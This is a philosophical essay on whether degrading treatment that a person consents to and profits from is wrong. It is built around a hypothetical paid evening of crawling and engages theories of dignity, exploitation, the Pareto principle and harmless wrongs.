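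*Bouyid* also depended on power, which may help the rich man's case. According to Trispiotis and Purshouse, an act is degrading only if it expresses the victim's unequal moral worth and the person acting has enough power or status to put the victim down. Otherwise it is merely an insult. They note that a slap in a police station means something different from a slap outside a pub. The man is much richer than Ruth, but she does not need his money, and she can end his authority over her by leaving. One could reply that she gave him power for the evening and that he used it to put her down, but power she could end so easily is weak. If Trispiotis and Purshouse are right, he may only have insulted her.

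Their discussion of consent also helps him. They argue that a gay person's consent to conversion therapy does not settle whether it is acceptable, partly because prejudice puts gay people under pressure to resist their sexuality. They say a choice has its full moral force only if someone makes it under the right conditions, but it is hard to think of better conditions than Ruth's. They also appeal to the serious harm the therapy can cause, but Ruth came to no harm. *Bouyid* is good evidence that treatment can be degrading without much suffering, but it is weak evidence about consent because nobody in that case had agreed to a slap.

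### What an act means

The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen (2002) argues more directly that an act can remain degrading when the victim agrees to it and benefits. In *Defending Dignity*, he holds that dignity requires our actions to convey respect, so whether an act violates someone's dignity depends on what it means. Some acts and institutions openly deny a person's worth, as he thinks slavery does even when the slave is content. Some gestures are insulting by arbitrary convention. More often, a type of act comes to express contempt because people who do it usually hurt others and disregard their wishes. He argues that every act of that type then has the same meaning, even an unusual one that hurts nobody.

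He compares this with words like "buzz" and "crunch", which got their meanings because they resembled certain sounds but now apply to sounds they don't resemble. He thinks good intentions can't make a contemptuous act respectful, just as a speaker can't change what these words mean by deciding to use them differently.

Dan-Cohen's main example is *State v. Brown*, a New Jersey case from the 1970s (not England's *R v Brown*). Brown habitually beat his wife when she drank, and claimed that they had agreed on this to help her overcome her alcoholism. The court rejected her consent as a defence. Dan-Cohen asks us to set aside the obvious reasons to distrust a husband who makes such a claim, and to suppose that she did consent and that the arrangement was good for her in the long run. He expects us to condemn the beating anyway. His explanation is that "the typical case of violence casts its shadow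 over the exceptional": the beating is still wife-beating, and it takes its meaning from the usual cases.

But boxers hit each other too, often much harder, and few people think they degrade each other. Dan-Cohen answers that we recognise boxing as a different practice with its own meaning, so even a boxer who despises his opponent conveys no disrespect by punching him. He likewise thinks that surgical castration is an affront to dignity when it is a punishment, even if the prisoner prefers it, but insults nobody when it is done for medical reasons. In *State v. Braxton*, a South Carolina court stopped a group of offenders from choosing castration over thirty years in prison.

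This makes a lot depend on how we classify what people do. Brown might have said that he was practising a rough treatment for alcoholism rather than wife-beating. Dan-Cohen would presumably answer that no such practice exists and that one husband cannot establish one. But it would be odd if whether Brown degraded his wife depended on how many other couples had made the same arrangement.

The contrast with boxing may have a simpler explanation. Boxers fight under the same rules and each may hit the other. Brown appointed himself his wife's disciplinarian and punished her as people used to punish children, which Waldron would call infantilization. Treating her this way would be degrading even if no other husband had ever beaten his wife. This beating may therefore have expressed contempt in its own right, so our reaction to the case is weak evidence that contempt carries over from typical acts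 to atypical ones.

It is similarly unclear how to classify Ruth's evening. If it is like guards making prisoners bark, Dan-Cohen's argument implies that it is degrading. If it is more like being hired to play the dog in a pantomime, perhaps it isn't. But the man also tells Ruth that she belongs on the floor, which is an explicit statement that she is inferior. A boxer who said that to his opponent between rounds would be insulting him, whatever the punches meant. We can therefore explain what is degrading about the evening without appealing to the usual meaning of crawling.

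### Should we change the meaning instead?

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, philosophers who defend markets in things like kidneys, object to arguments from social meaning because such meanings are conventional. If a convention makes a beneficial exchange look disrespectful, they think we should revise the convention rather than give up the exchange. Suppose that selling a kidney seems to express the idea that the human body is a mere commodity. If the sale would save a life, it would be better to stop reading that message into it. One could say the same about Ruth. In a society that saw the evening as just an eccentric way to earn £20,000, people like her could take the money without anyone thinking they had been degraded.

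Dan-Cohen already accepts that what an act expresses depends on the conventions of the culture in which it takes place, just as an Italian who says *mai* means "never" even though it sounds like the English "my". But he can reply that a convention remains in force until people change it. A man who uses an insulting word today insults someone, even if the word would be harmless in a better language. This is true, but it helps him little, because Brennan and Jaworski could grant that the man insulted Ruth and ask why an insult she accepted should matter more than her six months of leave.

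Another reply is that some conventions exist for good reason. Wife-beating expresses contempt because men who beat their wives have usually held them in contempt. If people stopped seeing the beatings as contemptuous while they continued, women would lose a useful warning and some of the protection that comes from other people's disapproval. But this reply defends the convention by its effects on welfare, so it gives a welfarist good reason to keep the convention in general but no obvious reason to apply it to Ruth.

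One can also argue that degradation varies less than the symbols do. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a tension in the Strasbourg court's judgment in *Tyrer*, a corporal punishment case. The Court called the assessment of degradation "relative" but elsewhere tried to argue that such punishment is degrading by its very nature. Waldron suggests a way to reconcile such claims. Being shaved might be degrading for a Muslim man but not for an American. In any culture, however, forcing people to act against their own convictions about modesty or piety degrades them, so the same standard applies even where convictions differ. This answers the worry about relativity quite well, but it doesn't help to condemn Ruth's evening, since nobody forced her to violate any principle she held.

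The reply that best fits Ruth's case is that the rich man wants the insulting message itself. A kidney patient wants a kidney, and any insult the sale conveys is an unwanted side effect, so we could change the convention and leave the exchange as it was. But if crawling came to mean no more than kneeling to tie a shoelace, the rich man would have no reason to pay for it and would have to find another way to tell Ruth that she was beneath him. Revising the convention would therefore end the exchange it was supposed to make acceptable. Brennan and Jaworski could still say that Ruth should be free to put up with contempt for a good price, and they may be right. But that is a claim about how much contempt matters, and the fact that people express contempt through conventional symbols doesn't support it.

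Trispiotis and Purshouse likewise deny that conversion therapy is wrong because of its message. They think it is wrong because it discounts people's interests without good reason, and that the message follows from this. Their account is therefore harder to dismiss as a matter of convention, but also harder to use against the rich man, who told Ruth what to expect, paid her what he promised and would have let her leave. One would have to say which of her interests he discounted.

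### Injury to the self

The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni tries to explain what makes treatment degrading without appealing to dignity. In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), he argues that the usual grounds for dignity, such as the capacity for rational choice, cannot explain why everyone has it equally. He begins instead with what is wrong with treating people as inferior. Kindle (2019), who reviewed the book for a social work journal, lists the five forms of such treatment he distinguishes: dehumanizing, infantilizing, objectifying, instrumentalizing and stigmatizing people.

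Sangiovanni thinks that these are sometimes wrong, and that social cruelty is what makes them wrong. He defines social cruelty as the "unauthorized, harmful, and wrongful" use of someone's vulnerability to attack or obliterate their capacity for an integral sense of self. To have such a sense, people need a social environment where they fit in, and some control over what they reveal of their inner lives and how they present themselves through their bodies. A guard who makes a prisoner bark uses the prisoner's own body to take away much of this control.

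Consent matters here because the definition includes the word "unauthorized". If Ruth authorised the man to treat her as a dog, then by this definition he was not socially cruel to her, however much he despised her. Sangiovanni makes a similar exception when he describes respect. *How We Are Morally Equal* (Galeotti 2018) quotes him as saying that respecting someone means treating the particulars of their life as opaque, and so as no concern of ours, "unless we have been authorized to do otherwise". People can therefore allow others a involvement in their lives that strangers have no right to. On this account, Ruth could apparently also give the man some control over how she presents herself, though he would have wronged her by taking it without her permission.

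Sangiovanni's definition also requires harm, and Ruth seems to have finished the evening with her sense of self intact. Even if the man attacked it and failed, she had authorised the attack. This account therefore gives the man a better defence than Waldron's or Dan-Cohen's.

Authorisation may not always be enough. Etinson raises the case of Harriet Beecher Stowe's Uncle Tom, whose sense of self is servile. If we must respect people's sense of self, it seems we should treat him as a subordinate. Sangiovanni replies that a servile self is "already fractured" and so does not warrant the same protection. One could add that a fractured self cannot authorise its own mistreatment, so some consent would not count. Etinson finds the reply strained, and it does seem too convenient to assume that nobody could be both servile and psychologically whole. In any case, the argument about fractured selves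 would not undermine Ruth's consent, because she thinks of the evening as a tedious job and does not doubt her own standing.

Ariel Zylberman raises a different objection, using an example that Maffettone (2018) reports in *Editor's Introduction*. Epictetus was a slave, but his master gave him the intellectual freedom to develop as a philosopher, and philosophy was central to his sense of self. The master treated him as a moral inferior without attacking that sense of self, so social cruelty cannot be essential to treating someone as a moral unequal. This is a good example against Sangiovanni, but its relevance to Ruth is limited because Epictetus had not agreed to be a slave. It may show that treating someone as a moral inferior can leave their sense of self intact, but it doesn't show that such treatment is wrong when the person consents.

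It is also doubtful whether Sangiovanni has abandoned the idea of dignity. Galeotti asks why we should describe inferiorizing treatment as an attack on the sense of self rather than on dignity. Etinson points out that Sangiovanni himself explains what is wrong with such treatment partly by its social meaning, the demeaning attitude it expresses. Etinson thinks this is what people ordinarily mean by a violation of dignity. Only one of the two parts of Sangiovanni's account applies to Ruth's case, since the man expressed a demeaning attitude but her sense of self was unharmed. Sangiovanni's definition of social cruelty suggests that he should not condemn the man.

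### Can a shared frame cancel the meaning?

Many people do something much like what Ruth did, for pleasure and with partners who respect them. In the film *Secretary*, a woman crawls on all fours to deliver letters as part of a sadomasochistic relationship with her employer. Payton (2025) argues in *Scenes as Games* that such scenes are games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A chess player could simply knock over the opponent's king, and the secretary could deliver her letters more easily on foot, but doing so would defeat the purpose of the activity. If crawling can be a move in a game, it may not express contempt, just as a boxer's punch doesn't.

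Mulert (2026) describes how a frame might cancel the meaning of an act, using the harder example of consensual rape role-play. Simulating a wrong is normally disrespectful to people who actually suffer it, but the context can counteract this if it affirms the values that the real act would violate. Partners take great care over consent, negotiating limits in advance and agreeing on a safe word that ends the scene immediately, and they look after each other afterwards. Mulert thinks this makes some, but not all, such role-play permissible.

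Some feminists have denied that framing domination as a game makes so much difference. Payton quotes Bat Ami Bar-On, who wrote in 1982 that sadomasochism "embodies the same values" as rape and other forms of sexual domination. In Bar-On's view, the participants eroticise domination, and calling it a game does not change what they enjoy. Payton agrees that a game can still be unethical. But enjoying a pretended hierarchy is different from believing in a real one. If two people regard each other as equals, and each knows that the other does, it is hard to see how either has treated the other as lower in rank.

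Sadomasochism between affectionate partners is a problem for Dan-Cohen's claim that nobody can knowingly perform a generally disrespectful act without offending against the other person's dignity. He could reply that sadomasochism is now a recognised practice, like boxing. But that would imply that the first couples to try it degraded each other, while later couples who did the same things with the same affection did not. It seems more plausible that the meaning of an act between two people depends partly on what they both understand by it, as it does when old friends call each other idiots.

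Ruth's evening resembles a sadomasochistic scene in that she agreed to it in advance and was free to stop. The difference is that she would have been walking out on real contempt, whereas a safe word stops a simulation of it. Payment doesn't distinguish the two, since another film that Payton discusses features a professional dominatrix.

The man respected Ruth's right to refuse, but he could do that and still think that she belongs on the floor, as he told her he did. He could point out that nobody negotiates with a dog or gives it a week to consider an offer. To bargain with Ruth he had to treat her as a person, and he had to keep doing so by leaving her free to go. He would be partly right, and his conduct is much better than a prison guard's. But people have often kept their bargains with those they looked down on. An aristocrat could pay his servants promptly, let them resign when they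 wished and still believe that they were a lower sort of human being.

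## If everyone is better off, what could be wrong?

A welfarist can accept that the rich man degraded Ruth and still ask why it matters, since the bargain left both of them better off and harmed nobody else. If he was still wrong to go through with it, then people sometimes have a duty to do what is worse for everybody concerned, which sounds perverse. Welfarists have developed this suspicion into two arguments. The first is a theorem about which outcomes are better, and the second, about which acts are permissible, comes from a long debate over sweatshops.

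### A theorem about outcomes

According to the Pareto principle, one state of the world is better than another if everyone is better off in it. The principle does not apply if even one person loses, so accepting it never commits anyone to sacrificing some people for others. In 2001 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard proved that, given one technical assumption, nobody can consistently accept this principle and also give weight to anything besides welfare. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004) restates the result in reply to critics. Kaplow and Shavell were thinking of principles such as "the punishment should fit the crime", but the proof applies equally to dignity.

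Suppose a rule F gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. If F is welfarist, two states get the same number whenever each person is equally well off in both. Now suppose F is not welfarist.

1. There must then be two states, x and y, in which each person is equally well off but which F ranks differently. Let x be the one that F ranks higher, so that F(x) > F(y).
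2. Change y by giving everyone a small extra amount, e, of some good that everybody always wants more of, such as money. Everyone is better off in this new state, y + e, than in y, and therefore better off than in x.
3. Assume that F is continuous in that good, so that a tiny change in the amount people have makes only a tiny change in the number. We can then choose e so small that F(y + e) is still lower than F(x).
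4. F therefore ranks x above y + e, although everyone is better off in y + e. This violates the Pareto principle.

To put numbers on this, suppose Ruth and the man are the only people in the world. (If we included everybody else, we would just have to give them a little money too.) Suppose also that a believer in dignity adds up their welfare and subtracts 10 points if anyone is degraded. If they both stay at home, each has 50 points, and the total is 100. Now imagine a duller and cheaper version of the evening that leaves each exactly as well off as staying at home. The total is 50 + 50 − 10 = 90. If we then give each of them money worth 2 points, the total is 52 + 52 − 10 = 94, which is still less than 100. The believer in dignity has to say that it would be better if they had both stayed at home, although both would be worse off.

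Reducing the penalty does not avoid the problem. If she subtracts only 1 point for degradation, she gets the same result when each of them gains a quarter of a point. The theorem is therefore most awkward for moderates, who might have expected to avoid such a drastic result by giving dignity very little weight.

A moderate needn't condemn Ruth's actual evening. Suppose that Ruth gained 20 points from it and the man gained 5. With a penalty of 10, the evening scores 70 + 55 − 10 = 115, well above the 100 for staying at home. The moderate would prefer that they had stayed at home only if the penalty were more than 25. The theorem implies only that the moderate will object to some mutually beneficial degradation, perhaps one with a much smaller fee.

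### Could dignity just break ties?

The continuity assumption in step 3 excludes one way of caring about dignity, which is to rank states by welfare and consider dignity only when welfare is tied. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, points out that a view of this kind counts something besides welfare and never violates the Pareto principle. On such a view, staying at home is better than the dull evening when each person has 50 points either way, but the evening becomes better if both get even a penny more. Any gain to both, however small, reverses the ranking, so the proof fails at step 3.

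Kaplow and Shavell objected that on views like Chang's, even "the tiniest amount of administrative cost savings" could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Under Chang's theories, fairness comes first except when everyone would be better off without it. He replied that a tiny saving would outweigh fairness only in those cases, where everyone would agree to waive their right to it. If people want to give up a right for a small gain, he sees nothing absurd in letting them.

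This is a good defence of fairness, but it doesn't help anyone who objects to Ruth's evening. If we treat dignity as Chang treats fairness, Ruth has a right against degradation that she may trade away, and she traded it for £20,000. We can escape the theorem this way only if we give up the claim that degradation is wrong regardless of consent.

In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang published a more technical objection. Economists who study social choice usually take welfarism to include two requirements. The first is that only people's welfare should matter when we compare states within one society. The second is that the method of comparison must not vary between societies for reasons unrelated to welfare, as it would if we gave extra weight to the poor only in countries with a history of slavery. The three critics accepted that the theorem established the first requirement,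 but said that Kaplow and Shavell needed stronger assumptions to establish the second.

In their 2004 reply, Kaplow and Shavell agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they opposed already violate the requirement within a single society. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime will distinguish between two legal systems for the same country even if every citizen is equally well off under both. Kaplow and Shavell are right, and the same is true of dignity, because a critic of Ruth's evening is comparing two ways things could have gone for the same two people.

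Still, perhaps the theorem should persuade only people who are already welfarists. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argues that it provides no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics. Someone who thinks degradation is bad in itself has no reason to accept the Pareto principle, which implies that this badness can never outweigh even a tiny gain that everyone shares. She may have found the principle obvious only because she was imagining cases where people get more food or money and nothing else changes.

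Even so, the principle has some appeal of its own. If Ruth and the man are both better off for the evening, it is natural to ask for whom staying at home would have been better. A believer in dignity can answer that one outcome may be better than another without being better for anyone, but many people who care about dignity would be surprised to find themselves saying so.

### From outcomes to acts

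Someone who condemns the man's treatment of Ruth may not have to reject the Pareto principle. The principle ranks states of the world, whereas a constraint limits what people may do. Suppose someone lies about his qualifications to get a job for which he is the only applicant, and turns out to be so good at it that he, his employer and all the customers are better off. We can be glad that he got the job and still think he shouldn't have lied. Similarly, one can think that the world is better for Ruth's evening, since two people gained and nobody lost, and also that the man violated a constraint by treating her as he did.

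In *Notes on Welfarist Versus Deontological Principles*, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) deny that deontological principles deserve any independent weight when we assess social policies, partly because following them sometimes leaves everyone worse off. A constraint against degradation does have this effect, since the man and Ruth are both worse off if he obeys it. But this counts decisively against the constraint only if people may always do what is better for everyone, and that does not follow from a theorem about how to rank outcomes. Taggart also notes that Kaplow and Shavell addressed their thesis to legal academics and policy analysts, and did not object to norms of fairness in everyday life. A welfarist who wants to defend the man's behaviour in his own house therefore needs a separate argument that such acts are permissible.

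### The nonworseness claim

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer described such an argument in his book on exploitation. Suppose that we accuse an employer of paying a worker unfairly little. He replies that he had a right not to hire her at all, that she is better off with the job than without it, and that hiring her therefore "can't be seriously wrong". Wertheimer called the central idea the nonworseness claim. It holds that a consensual, mutually beneficial deal cannot be morally worse than no deal. He did not accept it himself, as Faraci, in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, notes. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes as follows:

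1. The man had no duty to offer Ruth £20,000, or to have anything to do with her, so he could permissibly have left her alone.
2. The evening was consensual, and both of them were better off than if he had left her alone.
3. By the nonworseness claim, the evening was therefore not morally worse than leaving her alone.
4. An act that is no worse than a permissible one is itself permissible.
5. The evening was therefore permissible.

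Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, explains why premise 3 is appealing. We object to exploitation because we care about the people being exploited, so it seems strange to prefer that they get nothing. But he shows that the argument fails when premise 1 is false. In one of his examples, a man sells a dying woman the only available dose of a drug, which cost him $10, for 90 per cent of everything she will ever earn. She agrees and benefits, but he had a duty to sell it to her at a reasonable price, so he can't defend himself by pointing out that he might have let her die. The rich man had no comparable duty to Ruth.

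In a variation, ten dying people beg for the single dose, and Berkey argues that the nine who don't get it have complaints at least as strong as the buyer's. The stakes are lower in the accountant's case, since nobody would die if the rich man hired someone else. But suppose he had interviewed ten applicants who all understood what the job involved and wanted it. It would be odd if only the one he hired, whom the others envied, had a complaint.

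### Faraci's criticism

Most of the debate about the nonworseness claim concerns sweatshops. In Faraci's example, Owner offers Employee a full-time job that pays too little to cover his food and shelter. She could pay him more and still make a profit, since his wage is a small fraction of what his work earns her. But he has no better option, and would have none if her business didn't exist, so he takes the job. Nobody else is harmed. Faraci thinks Owner wrongs Employee by paying him so little, but he also thinks other people should not interfere if the only result would be that Owner withdraws the offer.

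Faraci argues that underpaying Employee can be wrong even if outsiders should let the arrangement go ahead, though some writers on sweatshops have assumed that these two judgments conflict. His reason is that outsiders and Owner have different options. Outsiders can only tolerate the low wage or destroy the job, because they have no right to force Owner to hire anyone. Owner, however, can hire Employee at a fair wage. One can consistently hold that helping people is optional, that anyone who shares out a benefit must do so fairly if they can, and that nobody may force others to do what they are free not to do. On these principles, Owner may refuse to hire Employee but may not underpay him, and outsiders should leave them alone.

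He also thinks that people accept the nonworseness claim because "morally worse" is ambiguous. The outcome may be worse if Employee has no job than if he has a badly paid one. But this does not mean that Owner would act just as badly by not hiring him, unless the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome. Even a consequentialist can reject the claim if she counts unfairness as bad in itself. The claim is obvious only to those who think that nothing matters except welfare and autonomy.

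Matt Zwolinski, who defends sweatshops, finds it puzzling that giving some help could be morally worse than giving none. Faraci admits that some duties of this kind would be bizarre. If people had no duty to give to charity, but anyone who gave at all had to give 10 per cent of their income, concern for the poor would require more of people simply because they had begun to act on it. But Owner and Employee create something valuable together, so Owner is not just helping. The question of how to divide that value fairly arises only because they create it together.

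This answer fits Ruth's case well. If the rich man had never contacted Ruth, he would have done her no good, but he also couldn't have told her that she belonged on the floor. The duty to treat someone respectfully may require little of us until we have dealings with them, and much more once we do. Premise 3 therefore assumes that only Ruth's consent and the benefits of the deal matter when comparing it with no deal, which a believer in dignity denies.

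Benjamin Ferguson objected in 2016 that it is inconsistent to prohibit what one is trying to promote. If we want fair wages because we care about workers, it seems self-defeating to condemn jobs that make them better off. Faraci replies that this assumes only outcomes matter, whereas acting fairly may matter in itself. The objection is even weaker against a constraint on degradation, because its defenders never claimed that the constraint was meant to make Ruth better off.

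Owner differs from the rich man in one important way. She can pay a fair wage and still get what she wants, which is profitable work, whereas he wants the contempt itself. He could give Ruth the money and ask for nothing in return, but then he wouldn't get what he wants.

This difference matters because Faraci also tries to show that a consequentialist can condemn Owner. He constructs a theory that puts fairness first when an agent can have both fairness and welfare, and welfare first when she has to choose. Owner can have both, so she may not underpay Employee. If we replace fairness with dignity, the rich man apparently does have to choose. Giving Ruth the money would respect her dignity, but it would produce less welfare overall if he would have enjoyed the evening more than it bored her. The theory would then allow him to go ahead with the evening. Only Faraci's non-consequentialist principles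 apply easily to Ruth's case. If people who benefit others must avoid degrading them when they can, the man should have given Ruth the money or left her alone.

### The all-or-nothing problem

Premise 4, that an act is permissible if it is no worse than a permissible one, is also less secure than it looks. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz describes a possible counterexample that the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by holding open a small gap, or save both by holding open a larger one. Holding open either gap will crush both your arms.

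You may save neither child and keep your arms, because nobody can demand that you give them up. But if you do give them up, it seems wrong to save only one child, since you could save the other without losing anything more. Yet saving one child is surely better than saving none, so in this case a wrong act does more good than a permissible one. If permissible acts were always better than wrong ones, we would have to tell someone who was willing to save only one child that she ought to let both of them die.

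Horton's solution is that people who are willing to lose their arms ought, because they are willing, to save both children, so it would be wrong for them to do nothing. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, doubts this. Suppose one person is willing to lose her arms but hesitates and finally keeps them, while another never considered helping. It would be odd if only the first had done wrong, because morality presumably does not "ask less of scrooges". Pummer thinks it is wrong to save only one child, but that if you are not going to save both, you may save one.

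Muñoz explains the case by distinguishing reasons from prerogatives. You have most reason to save both children and least reason to save neither, but you also have a prerogative to avoid great harm to yourself. That prerogative permits you to keep your arms, but not to sacrifice them and then let one child die when saving both would do you no further harm. An act can therefore be wrong even though it is better than a permissible alternative.

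If this is right, premise 4 is false, and the man's behaviour could be wrong even if it was no worse than leaving Ruth alone. But we still need a reason to think it was wrong. Saving only one child is wrong because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. The man, however, would have lost his evening if he had given Ruth the same money and asked for nothing in return.

A case from Horton (2019) raises the same difficulty. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You agree to give it to him only if he works in your sweatshop for 16 hours a day, 100 days in a row. Horton argues that it would be wrong to simply keep your money, because you could help Bob at no cost to yourself. His work is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could spend the surplus on easier conditions for him and still break even.

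Muñoz replies that breaking even is not always possible. Hong Kong admits foreign domestic workers on harsh terms, and it is far from obvious that its government could find terms on which it exactly broke even. Horton's solution would not help with Ruth anyway, since she faced no serious harm that the man could have prevented. Muñoz concludes that something else must be wrong with exploitation, perhaps that it violates a constraint, but he does not say which constraint.

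### Exploitation as degradation

Ruth Sample offers one answer in her 2003 book on exploitation. On her view, we exploit people when we gain from dealing with them in a way that fails to respect their value. We may do this by neglecting their basic needs, taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, or buying something from them that should not be for sale. Most philosophers think mutually beneficial exploitation is wrong because the exploiter takes an unfair share, but Berkey lists Sample among those who think it is wrong because it is disrespectful or degrading. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, distinguishes theories based on harm and benefit from those based on respect or on freedom, and Sample's is based on respect.

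Sample's view would explain why an employer can wrong a worker by giving her a bad job but not by giving her no job. An employer who never meets a worker does not degrade her, even though he does not help her. The view would also give Muñoz the constraint he needs.

But Ruth the accountant is not much like a sweatshop worker. All her basic needs are met, she has suffered no injustice that the man could take advantage of, and £20,000 is a very generous fee for a tedious evening. The only one of Sample's reasons that might apply is that Ruth sold something that should not be for sale. Frydman made a similar claim about Wackenheim when he insisted that dignity must stay outside commerce, but the claim still needs an argument. We can't base that argument on our reactions to sweatshops, because the workers' hunger and low pay may be what disturbs us.

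Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, counts Sample among the philosophers whose accounts of exploitation reduce to unfairness. If he is right, her theory gives no objection to the rich man, because he paid Ruth handsomely.

### Does valid consent remove the wrong?

Ferguson more directly challenges those who condemn mutually beneficial exploitation. He accepts that unfair terms are wrong unless something overrides the wrong, but argues that valid consent does override it. In one of his examples, a well-paid academic takes a badly paid side job to pay for her photography. She understands the terms, and nobody has deceived or threatened her. Ferguson thinks her employer does not wrong her, however unfair the wage is.

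He argues that people may give their labour away or sell it for a fair price, so it is hard to see why they may not sell it for something in between. He once considered selling a neighbour an old watch worth about $75 for $20, before his partner persuaded him to give it away. He could validly have agreed to charge $75, $20 or nothing. He points out that people can validly consent to deals that harm them, such as buying cigarettes. If so, they should be able to consent to an unfair deal that leaves them better off.

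Faraci denies that people who accept unfair terms have waived their claim to better ones. If I owe you $100 and will pay you only $50, you may take the $50 because you can't get any more, but I still owe you the rest. Ferguson's account of coercion suggests an answer. A debtor who threatens to pay nothing is coercing you, because he has no right to withhold the money, and coercion invalidates consent. An employer who is free not to hire anyone makes no such threat when he says he will walk away. This seems right about the photographer, though an employer may not be equally free to walk away from someone who is starving.

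Ruth's consent easily passes Ferguson's tests, because the man neither deceived nor pressured her. But Ferguson's conclusion covers only the wrong of imposing unfair terms. He allows that some rights may be inalienable, and that consent may not remove other wrongs, such as trading in things that should not be for sale. He therefore leaves open whether Ruth's consent made it permissible to degrade her.

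His argument about prices does not settle the question. It works for labour because hardly anyone objects to volunteering or to fair pay, but there is no similar agreement about degradation. Someone who thinks the man should not degrade Ruth for £20,000 will also think he should not degrade her for nothing, and nobody has suggested that there is a fair price.

The watch example also depends on the seller's attitude. If Ferguson sells his watch for $20 as a favour, he is not the victim of an unfair deal, because he doesn't want any more for it. Ruth's attitude can't change the evening in the same way, because the contempt is the man's.

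Ferguson also argues from theories of rights, and this argument may well apply to Ruth. Will theorists think that people can waive any right they have, so on their view Ruth waived any right she had against degradation. Interest theorists think that rights protect people's interests, and some of them allow rights that people can't waive. Ferguson replies that an unfair job serves a worker's interests better than no job. If her interests were enough to rule out the unfair job, they should also be enough to give the employer a duty to hire her, and he has no such duty. Likewise, the evening served Ruth's interests better than no offer would have, and nobody thinks that the man had to make her an offer. On this reasoning, a right against degradation that Ruth couldn't waive would have to protect something other than her interests on balance.

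The comparison with cigarettes is harder to answer. If Ruth may let a tobacco company sell her cigarettes that could shorten her life, it is not obvious why she may not let a man insult her in return for six months' leave. A believer in dignity could reply that Ruth may risk her health but may not give away her standing as a person. But many who believe in dignity also say that nobody can lose it, whatever they agree to. If they are right, Ruth kept all of her dignity, and it is unclear what she gave away.

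## Can someone be wronged without being harmed?

If Ruth gave nothing away, a welfarist may doubt that she has anything to complain about. Defenders of dignity can reply that people sometimes have a complaint even when they have lost nothing. Their best evidence is cases where the victim never feels the treatment or finds out about it.

### Victims who never know

In *State v. Minkowski*, a gynaecologist was accused of raping several patients during medical examinations. The women had come back for further appointments without realising what he was doing. Dan-Cohen expects everyone to agree that he raped them whether or not they ever found out. Yet it is hard to say how he had harmed them before they found out. Nobody alleged a physical injury, and the women could hardly have been distressed by something they didn't know about.

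Minkowski's patients eventually learned the truth, and presumably suffered for it. In *The Wrongness of Rape*, the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute (2000) avoid this complication with an invented case. A man rapes an unconscious woman, leaves no injury or other trace, and tells nobody. She never learns of it. To rule out later effects, Gardner and Shute add that a bus kills the man as he leaves the house, and would have killed him anyway. They conclude that he plainly wronged her even though nobody's life went worse. They call this the pure case of rape because it contains the wrong without the harms that usually come with it.

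They also have an argument from ordinary cases, for readers who distrust a verdict about such a contrived story. Women who know that someone has raped them often feel humiliated or lose their trust in men, and these reactions depend on what they think the rapist did to them. If rape were wrong only because victims react badly, they would have no reason to react badly, and their distress would be irrational. The distress is clearly not irrational, so there must already be something wrong with rape that victims are responding to. In a later essay Gardner says that treating survivors as passive sufferers of senseless feelings "only adds insult to injury".

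This argument is better than the story about the bus, and it works for degradation too. When guards force a prisoner to bark, he has good reason to feel humiliated because they are degrading him, so that feeling can't be all that is wrong with what they do. But the argument shows only that the wrong isn't the victim's reaction. It might still be some other loss of welfare that gives the victim a reason to react, such as losing control over her own body. Gardner and Shute define harm as a change for the worse in someone's prospects, but a welfarist with a broader idea of what is good for people need not accept that definition.

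### A nap in someone else's bed

Some much less serious cases have the same structure. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines an intruder who takes a secret nap in your house. In Healey's version (*The Power of Consent*, 2016), you are away on holiday, the intruder damages nothing, and you never find out. Healey also borrows a case from David Archard, in which someone swabs the mouth of a person who is fast asleep. Neither victim is worse off in any obvious way, but most people think both acts required permission.

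John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) argues that liberals should replace it with another of Mill's ideas, that each individual is sovereign over their own body and mind. If your home is yours to control, an intruder wrongs you by using it without your permission, even if he does no damage.

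Intruders often do damage, but Healey doubts that this risk explains why we condemn them all, because our verdict hardly changes if the intruder knows your holiday dates and can be sure that he will disturb nothing.

Gardner and Shute give a similar example about property but explain it differently. An estate agent who has the keys to a house takes a pile of old clothes from the attic and gives them to a charity shop. The owner had forgotten the clothes, had no use for them and never notices that they are gone. Gardner and Shute think that the agent violated the owner's rights, but only because people in general benefit from a system in which everyone controls their own things. A welfarist could accept that explanation. Gardner and Shute deny that it could explain what is wrong with rape, because a person's body is part of her and not a useful thing that she happens to own. They think the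 basic wrong of rape is the "sheer use of a person", which treats her as an object.

So even Gardner and Shute think that some harmless wrongs are wrong only because they breach a useful practice. The secret nap may well be one of these, and if so, it is not evidence for dignity.

### Deepfakes that nobody will ever see

Software has made it easy to do things in private that may wrong other people. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, discusses a case that Carl Öhman published in 2020. Someone uses AI to make a pornographic video of a woman from pictures she has posted online. The technology guarantees that neither she nor anybody else can ever learn that the video exists.

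Kirkpatrick thinks the maker wrongs her. Following the philosopher David Owens, he distinguishes our interest in not being hurt from our interest in having authority over what others may do to us. He compares the video to a forged cheque. You owe someone £50 and mean to pay, but before you do, he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself the £50. He gets only what you owed him, but the payment was yours to make. Similarly, the maker of the video uses the woman's face to produce a performance that only she had the authority to give.

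People are less sure that a private sexual deepfake is wrong than that rape is. Kirkpatrick admits that some see such a deepfake as a sexual fantasy aided by technology, and that the disagreement is "a genuine intuition stalemate". He offers his theory as an explanation for those who already think the deepfake is wrong.

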